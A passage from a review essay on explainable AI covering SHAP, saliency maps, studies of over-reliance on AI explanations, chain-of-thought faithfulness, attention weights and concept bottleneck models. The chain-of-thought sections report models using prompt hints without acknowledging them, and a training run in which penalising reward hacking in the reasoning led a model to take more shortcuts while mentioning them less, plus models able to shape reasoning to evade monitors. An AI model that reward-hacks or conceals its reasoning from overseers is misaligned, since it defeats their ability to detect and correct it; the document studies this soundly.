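Other methods do depend on the model but measure something other than what the user wants to know. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features, while a borrower may want to know how the prediction would change if one feature changed. More accurate SHAP scores would not help this borrower, who needs the model rerun with that feature changed. Differences in what the methods measure may also explain many of the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found.

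A reader can also infer too much from an accurate and relevant explanation. For example, a reader may apply a gradient to a large change in the input when it correctly describes only a tiny one. A developer may see no suspicious cue in the saliency maps for ten images and conclude that the model uses none. Developers can also build models so that their explanations look harmless. Testing the explanation for faithfulness will not prevent these mistakes, because they come from using one explanation to predict the model's behaviour elsewhere. To make that prediction, the reader needs either a known limit on how the model can behave or more tests of the model itself.

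The hospital tag is harder to classify because the similarity scores cannot distinguish between two possible reasons a map highlighted a tag that the model ignored. The method may have been responding to the tag's sharp edges, or the model's score may have been slightly sensitive to those pixels, but never enough to change its answer.

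## What explanations do to the people who read them

An unfaithful explanation misleads people only if they believe it. Researchers usually test this by asking people to answer questions with help from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and showing explanations to only some participants. People over-rely on the AI when they accept a wrong answer from it, and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. A good explanation would reduce both mistakes. The results conflict, partly because some researchers asked people how much they trusted the AI and others counted how many answers people got right.

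### Trust in wrong answers

Even an empty explanation can win people's trust. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues, in which "placebic" explanations, which gave no insight into a recommendation, produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. But people who say they trust a system may still check its answers.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that misleading explanations led experts to trust a black box they would otherwise have rejected. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) cites this work and tests explanations from a language model. In the study, 205 people each saw 40 questions, along with an answer and a short explanation for each one. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and the model had instructions to defend them. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for each rating.

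| Reason for the rating | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The person's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People named the explanation as their reason about 65% of the time, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. This may overstate the problem, because someone who spotted an error would probably have credited their own knowledge instead, so the wrong answers in this group would mostly be ones people hadn't noticed were wrong. Difficulty also mattered. On easy questions, trust averaged 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones, but on hard questions people trusted the wrong answers slightly more.

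Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), of possible answers to 100 common-sense questions. Each answer came with a language model's argument for it, against it, or both. Compared with earlier ratings made without arguments, a supporting argument raised the average rating of wrong answers by almost half a point, and an opposing argument lowered the average rating of right answers by more than a point. For questions about social situations, wrong answers with a supporting argument averaged 2.81 and right answers with an opposing one averaged 2.72, so one-sided arguments could make wrong answers seem more likely than right ones. When both arguments were shown, ratings of right answers still fell by about 0.7.

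*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that people find the explanations language models give for their own answers persuasive even when the answers are wrong. The studies do not quite show this, because the researchers had told the models which answers to defend.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use because its participants had no way to check the answers. Some saw the model's written reasoning or an explanation produced afterwards. Both made people more likely to accept an answer, whether right or wrong. Only a paired format, called a "dual explanation" in the study, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

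### Gains from following the AI more often

If an AI is usually right, an explanation can improve people's accuracy just by making them follow the AI more often. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

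| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall result, though the overall differences between formats were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, written explanations did the most damage, and the difference from showing the prediction alone was statistically significant.

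Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases that the AI gets right, the explanation is worth adding only if

4.8 × p > 6.5 × (1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 0.58. The AI in this experiment was right 83% of the time. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, the written explanations would leave them less accurate than the bare prediction.

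*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) makes a similar point about an earlier study by Lai and Tan, in which explanations improved decisions. With explanations, people tended to become more willing to accept the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong, and their results improved because the AI was much more accurate than they were. In the 2020 paper's own experiment, explanations neither improved accuracy nor helped people judge when to trust the AI.

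The effect of an explanation is also hard to separate from the effect of better advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases to diagnose. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. But the model itself got 16 cases right when it explained its steps and 15 when it didn't.

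Step-by-step explanations still did better in an analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the explanations had no significant effect, though that comparison left out cases where AI help had made more difference. The explanations do not seem to have helped radiologists catch mistakes. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 30.6% of the time with the plain answer.

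### Mistakes that readers can see

Explanations can also make people's decisions worse. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues in which human-AI teams performed worse with explanations than without them. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues object in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) that the study's design did not isolate the effect of the explanations.

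Senoner and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked images of 200 circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the areas that contributed to the score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective or diseased cases that people identified and the share of normal cases that they passed as normal.

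| | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The paper concludes that experts with heat maps were more likely to follow right predictions and to overrule wrong ones, and Hatherley and colleagues quote this in defence of post-hoc explanations. This is true of the factory workers, but the radiologists with heat maps overruled fewer wrong predictions than those without. They performed better because they followed more of the right ones. Both groups of radiologists found about 90% of the lesions, but those with heat maps raised false alarms on about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays, compared with about 14 for the others. The AI's accuracy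 figures imply that it made only five mistakes on each set of images, so both experiments provide little evidence about catching mistakes.

The factory workers may have done better at catching mistakes because they could check whether the AI was right. They had a picture of a faultless board, and the heat map showed them where to compare it with the board they were inspecting. A missing component is obvious to someone looking at the right spot, while a faint shadow on an X-ray can stay ambiguous. When the researchers repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heat maps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for experienced workers, which suggests that readers do not need much expertise if a mistake is easy to see.

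In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. An AI might explain its calorie estimate for a meal by giving an estimate for each ingredient. Someone who can't judge the whole meal will probably find the ingredients hard to judge too, and may accept the total.

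They tested this idea in five experiments with mazes. In the first, 340 people said which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The drawn paths reduced over-reliance in mazes 50 squares wide, but not in mazes of 10 or 25 squares, which took less effort to solve without help. Later experiments found less over-reliance when the explanation was easier to check, such as a drawn path instead of a list of directions like "left, up, right", and when people earned more for a right answer.

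The maze explanations were unusually helpful because people could check an answer by seeing whether its path crossed a wall. They were not faithful to any model, since there was no real AI and the researchers had chosen the suggestions and drawn the paths themselves. SHAP scores for a loan application do not let people check the answer in this way, because even perfectly accurate scores would not show whether the applicant will repay.

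Wang and Yin (2021) studied whether explanations help people understand the model itself. According to Hatherley and colleagues, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. This could help a borrower who wants a different decision, but it does not mean people can tell when the model is wrong. In the experiments on apartment prices, seeing a simple model's weights helped people predict its outputs but made them worse at correcting its biggest mistakes.

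### Expertise and timing

Readers who know the subject can check an explanation against what they know. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers much more than wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues reported that physicians resisted wrong advice, but their evidence is less clear. They asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin conditions in 12 photographs. AI help raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong suggestions barely lowered it. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong suggestions could not have lowered their accuracy by much.

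Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong. Each person saw only two or three wrong suggestions on average. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still count as deferential in about three cases out of four. The measure therefore partly reflects how hard people found the task.

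The timing of the advice may also matter. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, calls this a weak point in the physicians' resistance to bad advice. But each of the eight combinations of format and timing had only about 19 physicians, and timing made no significant difference to final accuracy. The recommendation that doctors make their own diagnosis first is still sensible, because in the apartment experiments the harm from seeing the weights disappeared when people wrote down their own estimates first.

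These experiments mostly gave explanations to people judging an answer, such as a radiologist with an X-ray, not to people affected by a decision, such as a rejected borrower.

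## Language models that explain themselves

When Lipton listed text explanations among the post-hoc forms, producing them usually required a second model trained to write. A large language model, a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, can write its own explanations. Anyone can ask it why it gave an answer, and it will produce a fluent reason. Many current models also write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Text is therefore probably the form of explanation most people now encounter, and few of them will ever see a saliency map.

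Written explanations have also caught on partly because they are easier to produce and understand. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that methods such as LIME take a lot of computation on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that only experts can use the methods that study a network's internals. A written reason adds a few words to the model's output, and anyone can read it.

### Reasons before and after the answer

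A language model can write its reasons before or after its answer. Researchers call the text before the answer a chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, by rewarding good results, to write long chains of thought.

Genuine and post-hoc reasoning can look identical. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected examples of both. For genuine reasoning, the researchers told a model to solve a problem step by step and kept the text only if the answer was correct. For post-hoc reasoning, they gave the model the correct answer and asked for "clear, convincing" steps leading to it.

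The best-known example of a model giving an unfaithful explanation after its answer involves simple addition. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarized the work. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the approximate sum, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

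That explanation correctly describes how to add, but not how this model added. Anthropic suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, and had learned to do arithmetic separately. The mistake is harmless to someone who only wants the sum, but matters more to someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour. The schoolbook method works for numbers of any length, so a reader who believed the explanation might expect the model to add twenty-digit numbers just as reliably, which the two routes do not guarantee. To be sure how a network adds, people have to study the network itself. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) did this in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, training a model to add whole numbers and then verifying it in full.

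Herrewijnen and colleagues may overstate the case when they argue that language models have no access to the process that generates their outputs. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, note that a network recreates the same internal numbers for the earlier text each time it adds a word, so some of the original calculation is still there when the explanation begins. But ordinary training does little to make the model report that calculation, and a lot to make it write what a person would write.

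### Is a chain of thought post-hoc?

Whether a chain of thought is post-hoc depends on what it has to come after. The model writes it after training, so the three-stage scheme would put it under post-modeling. It is also post-hoc in Lipton's sense when people read it as an explanation, because it need not show how the model works. But the model writes it before the answer and takes it as input when writing the answer, so deleting it can change the answer, which deleting a SHAP score cannot do to a prediction.

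Coming first doesn't prove that the reasoning made a difference, though. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into two stages:

P(R, A | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

Q is the question, R the reasoning and A the answer. The first factor is the probability of writing that reasoning, and the second is the probability of giving that answer after that reasoning. If a model already favours an answer, that preference could influence both stages.

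To measure the preference, Wan and colleagues calculated the probability that a model gave to each option when it answered without reasoning. They then used entropy to see how evenly it had spread these probabilities over the n options:

entropy = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An entropy of 1 means the model gave every option the same probability, and 0 means it gave one option all of the probability. If it gave one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy would be 0.12.

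On common-sense questions, the language model Mistral-7B wrote shorter reasoning when its initial preference was strong. That reasoning focused on supporting one answer, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others, and more often ended up supporting the original choice. When the model was confident in a wrong answer at the start, reasoning seldom corrected it. Reasoning lowered its accuracy on these questions from 71.1% to 69.0%. On algebra problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 21.7% to 34.3% for Mistral-7B and from 24.4% to 52.8% for another model, OLMo2-7B.

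These are correlations in small models, but other research suggests the same thing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that it can be "performative" when the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which answers depended more on the written reasoning when the problem took more computation or the model was tuned for reasoning. Larger models without that tuning tended to answer without relying on what they had written. So a chain of thought for a long calculation is usually part of how the model reaches its answer, while one for an easy question may be post-hoc even though it comes before the answer.

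### Text that carries a computation without describing it

Even reasoning that a model needs may not describe what the model does. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a person who must solve a problem written on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, which leaves only enough time to read the board and add one word. The person would write down whatever they needed for the next round, such as a partial result or a private abbreviation, and leave out most of their thinking.

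A language model works under a similar limit:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Sₖ is the text so far, M is the network, and ⊕ means appending the new word. The network can do only a limited amount of calculation for each word, and only the text carries over to the next one. Writing more words lets the network spread a long calculation over many steps.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that builds each number from the earlier ones will write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 before it reaches 42, and it needs all five. Yet they don't show how it got there. One program could calculate

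1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

and another could use a shortcut formula that reduces to

14 × 18 / 6 = 42

Both would leave the same text. A program that calculated two numbers per round and wrote down only the second would leave 1, 5, 42, omitting half the steps. A program could also add 10 to every number it wrote and subtract 10 before each calculation. Its text would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the program would still work, but anyone who took the numbers at face value would be misled.

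Therefore, if changing the text changes the answer, that is only partial evidence of faithfulness. It shows that the text affects the computation, but not that the model uses the words with the meaning a reader gives them.

Levy and colleagues go further and deny outright that reasoning text is a faithful explanation. Their examples show only that it can be unfaithful. A model trained on human text has no obvious need for a private code, and someone who reads 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 does learn which intermediate results the program had available. Jacovi and Goldberg, who is also a co-author of the Levy paper, had argued in 2020 that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. That view fits chains of thought better than a flat denial does.

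### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The standard test of a chain of thought is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biases to multiple-choice questions. In one version, the prompt opened with worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), and in another it suggested an answer. The biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still use the test's design.

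Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models in 2025, with six kinds of hint. Researchers now usually report

acknowledgement rate = answers that switched to the hint, with reasoning that acknowledges it / all answers that switched to the hint

If 60 of 200 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those 60, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 25%, and DeepSeek-R1's was 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that the hint was disclosed. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate only modestly before it levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

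Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, as judged by another language model. The rate varied from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

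Young also counted acknowledgements using a keyword search, with a panel of three language models judging the unclear cases. The results for the five hints that added text to the question were as follows.

| Hint | Single judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
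| Hidden data about the question include this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most in the cases involving the professor. A keyword search counts any mention of an expert's opinion, but the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If a chain of thought notes that a professor prefers option B and then argues for B from physics alone, the keyword search would count it as faithful and the judge might not. Both methods are defensible, and the choice between them changes the faithfulness rate by more than 40 percentage points.

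DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main analysis, almost twice the figure that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the gap. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that the result also depends on where and how a cue is given. An acknowledgement rate therefore describes a model under particular test conditions, so a buyer who compared two models using figures from different studies could easily pick the wrong one.

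Users who see only the final answer, not the reasoning, would usually not find out about the hint. By a rougher keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of Young's chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young infers that models recognize a hint's influence and suppress it in their outputs. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so the final answers may have left out the hint simply because they were short.

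Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and that even a missing comma can change an output. If a model switches from the right answer to one of three wrong ones at random, it will pick the hinted option a third of the time, and leaving out the hint would not make its explanation misleading in those cases. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and by making them open-ended so that a chance match is unlikely.

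An explanation that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, but the steps it gives may still have contributed to the answer. Readers also cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether the answer is correct. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, though less faithful answers tended to come with greater uncertainty.

### A penalty that fell on the reasoning

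Lipton warned most strongly about explanations that developers optimize to satisfy people. The clearest modern case was an accident at Google. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results.

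A penalty on the reasoning can fall for two reasons. The model may take fewer shortcuts, or it may write about them less. According to the company's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the second happened:

- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

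If those features are a reasonable measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who judged progress by reading the reasoning would have seen far less talk of hacking and concluded that training was working.

The safety report passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* also describes a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the text caused the decline. Both runs were small in scale, and the affected run was not part of any model that Google released, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

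The penalty favoured text that did not mention shortcuts, and training produced such text, even though nobody at Google was trying to make the reasoning look good and no human reader had to be pleased. This makes the case stronger than Lipton's example of admissions officers, whose motives are open to argument. The episode also shows that a chain of thought can lose its value as evidence while the model still uses it to solve problems. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

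### How much credit written reasons deserve

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. The paper concerns language models that explain human decisions, but its argument also applies to models that explain their own. For example, someone might turn down a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100. A model predicts the refusal and gives the rationale that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The prediction is correct and the rationale is plausible, but neither shows that dislike of losses was the reason, because the person may have misread the odds or disapprove of gambling.

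Wang's test compares the model with a weaker system, such as a program that receives the choice and makes up a reason for it. Ehsan and colleagues' Frogger network was such a program. If readers find the weaker system's reasons just as convincing, the researcher can credit the model only with producing rationales. To credit it with more, the researcher has to name the supposed cause and test it, for example by describing the same outcomes as gains and checking whether the person chooses differently.

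The standard is demanding, but Wang's "not yet" implies that evidence could meet it. By that standard, we would not accept a model's claim that it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, because tracing the network contradicted it. We could give some credence to a chain of thought if changing a stated step changed the answer as that step implied.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask what people can do with a self-explanation. A doctor could ask a model for the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, treat the answer as a set of arguments, and then make the decision themselves. A model could also put the output of a more faithful method into plain words, but Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that it may add causal claims that weren't in that output and that someone should check the result.

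They insist that usefulness complements faithfulness and cannot replace it, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also say that the value of such text does not lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. Whether these claims conflict depends on who is acting on the explanation. The doctor can check each argument against the patient's record, and a good argument remains good even if it played no part in the model's output. A rejected borrower has to meet the model's actual criteria, so an unfaithful reason is useless to them, however convincing it sounds.

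Others treat written reasoning as imperfect but useful evidence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other language models did. The value of this evidence depends heavily on how often models mention such cues.

| Acknowledgement rate | Swayed answers that a reader would catch | Swayed answers among the rest |
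|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 of 20 | 15 of 95 (16%) |
| 90% | 18 of 20 | 2 of 82 (2%) |

At either rate, a mention of the hint is a good reason to distrust the answer, but the lack of a mention is reassuring only at the higher rate. At the lower rate, 25%, finding no mention reduces the probability that the hint swayed the answer only from 20% to 16%.

This is the most reasonable position for anyone overseeing a model today, provided they measure the rate for their own model and task and do not assume it will last. Research on monitoring has also found that some models can control what their reasoning contains when told to, and Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this. In Google's accidental run, the reasoning became less open about shortcuts within a single course of training.

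## How the taxonomy sorts research, and the methods it sorts badly

Most methods are easier to classify than a chain of thought, and many surveys organize the field with some version of Lipton's division.

### Two groups, three stages or six components

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adopted Lipton's three levels of transparency but treated them as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a small decision tree can be simulatable even if its training procedure has few guarantees. The survey also changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency from understanding the training procedure to understanding how the model gets from input to output.

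In *Definitions, Methods, and Applications in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) divided methods into model-based and post-hoc. Christoph Molnar's textbook uses much the same two groups under other names. Murdoch and colleagues also separated predictive accuracy (how well the model predicts) from descriptive accuracy (how well an interpretation captures what the model learned). Model-based methods may sacrifice predictive accuracy, and post-hoc methods may have low descriptive accuracy. This distinction is helpful because it makes faithfulness something to measure in both groups.

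Other surveys divide the field more finely. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Minh and colleagues (2022) used the familiar three stages. That review uses six components, on the grounds that most surveys cover only the explanation of predictions. The components are data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality and the channel through which people receive the explanation.

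Speith (2022) compared such schemes in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* and found that they rest on different principles. Some classify methods by how they work, some by what they produce, and some by concepts such as stage and scope. LIME, for example, alters inputs, produces scores for features, and is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, so surveys using different schemes could classify it differently while agreeing on what it does.

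A single survey can also mix these principles. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed over 100 studies of AI for examining tissue samples in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They put LIME in a "perturbation-based" family and SHAP in a "feature-based" one, although Kernel SHAP works much as LIME does. They also sort methods by stage, as intrinsic or post-hoc. They say their use of "transparency" follows Lipton, who meant understanding a system's mechanism, but they define it as disclosing enough about the system for others to scrutinize and govern it.

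Some policy papers rely on the same division. *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024), from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urged policy makers to challenge post-hoc explanations. In *Managing explanations*, the Bank for International Settlements (2025) suggested that regulators could let banks give up some explainability for better performance if they manage the risks. Innani and colleagues report that 37 experts convened by the cancer society ESMO called explainability recommended but not essential for AI-based biomarkers. A rule that simply favoured intrinsic methods would be too crude, because it would favour attention weights and concept bottleneck models, whose explanations can also mislead.

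### Attention weights

An attention mechanism is a part of a neural network that controls how much each word of a text counts. In the models at the centre of the dispute, a network called an LSTM first reads the text and calculates a list of numbers h for each word. The attention mechanism then gives each word a weight α, and the weights add up to 1. The final layer receives only the weighted sum

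c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

If "brilliant" has an attention weight of 0.6 in a film review, a reader might conclude that the model called the review positive mainly because of that word. Innani and colleagues classify attention weights as intrinsic because the model calculates them while making its prediction, but discuss them alongside gradient methods, which are post-hoc, for what they call organizational convenience.

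Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights largely fail to provide meaningful explanations. They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of leaving the word out, and often found little correlation. They then replaced the attention weights in each trained model while keeping the rest of the model fixed. At first they shuffled the weights. Later they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same prediction, and they found such weights for many texts.

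A small example shows why this is often easy. Suppose a text has three words, with h equal to 1, 2 and 3. Putting all the weight on the middle word gives a weighted sum of 2. Putting half on the first word and half on the last also gives 2, so the prediction is the same, but the two sets of weights highlight completely different words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights separately for each text, without training a model to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. This second point is fair, if limited. Other weights that would have given the same output do not change which weights the model used.

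They proposed four tests:

1. Train the model with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets this barely lowered the score, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them, reasoning that attention cannot explain much if the model does not need it.
2. Train the model again from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a good deal between these ordinary runs, which made Jain and Wallace's alternatives less remarkable.
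3. Train a simpler network that reads each word in isolation, and impose the LSTM's attention weights on it. If the weights are arbitrary, they should not help.
4. Train a complete second model to make similar predictions with attention weights as different as possible, then put those weights through the third test.

The table gives results from the last two tests as F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number. A perfect score is 1.

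| Weights imposed on the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were clearly more useful than the deliberately different weights on three datasets. On the anaemia records, the two sets were equally useful, so the different weights were a credible alternative there.

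These results are good evidence that attention weights pick out words that matter for the task, but weaker evidence about what the LSTM did with those words. An LSTM's numbers for one word also contain information about its neighbours, so a high weight on "brilliant" may partly reflect a "not" just before it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that attention correlates poorly with other measures of importance, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Attention weights are a step in the model's calculation, but they don't necessarily rank the words by their effect on the output.

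Removing words tests their effect on a prediction more directly. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) recounts a study in which Serrano and Smith removed words to see how soon the prediction flipped. It flipped sooner when they ranked words by attention combined with its gradient than by attention alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention to explain predictions about legal cases, but its researchers check the explanations by removing the sentences with the highest weights. Lipton asked for this kind of evidence from post-hoc methods, and it is just as necessary for explanations based on attention.

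### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first scores an input for concepts that people have chosen, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray. A second, usually simple, model then calculates the prediction from those scores alone. Innani and colleagues class these models as intrinsic. A doctor can read the scores, correct one that looks wrong and see how the prediction changes.

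However, the scores can carry more information than their names suggest. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a model recommends knee surgery using a single concept, and its X-rays come from two hospitals.

| X-ray | Hospital | Score for bone spurs | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spurs | A | 0.05 | No |
| No spurs | B | 0.10 | No |
| Spurs | A | 0.90 | Yes |
| Spurs | B | 0.95 | Yes |

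The exact scores also reveal the hospital, even though the concept seems to work perfectly because the rounded scores are always right. If surgeons at hospital B operate more often, the second model might learn to recommend surgery whenever the score is above 0.92. A reader would think the model recommended surgery only on strong evidence of spurs, when it was recommending surgery for patients with spurs at hospital B. If a doctor at hospital A confirmed the spurs and corrected the score to 1, the model would treat the patient as if they came from hospital B.

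Training the two steps together encourages leakage, because extra information in the scores can improve the final prediction. Developers can test for leakage by rounding the scores before the second step. If accuracy drops, the model was using something besides the yes-or-no concepts, although part of the drop may come from losing legitimate uncertainty about unclear X-rays. In Lipton's terms, a person can simulate the second step but not the network that produces the scores.

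### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

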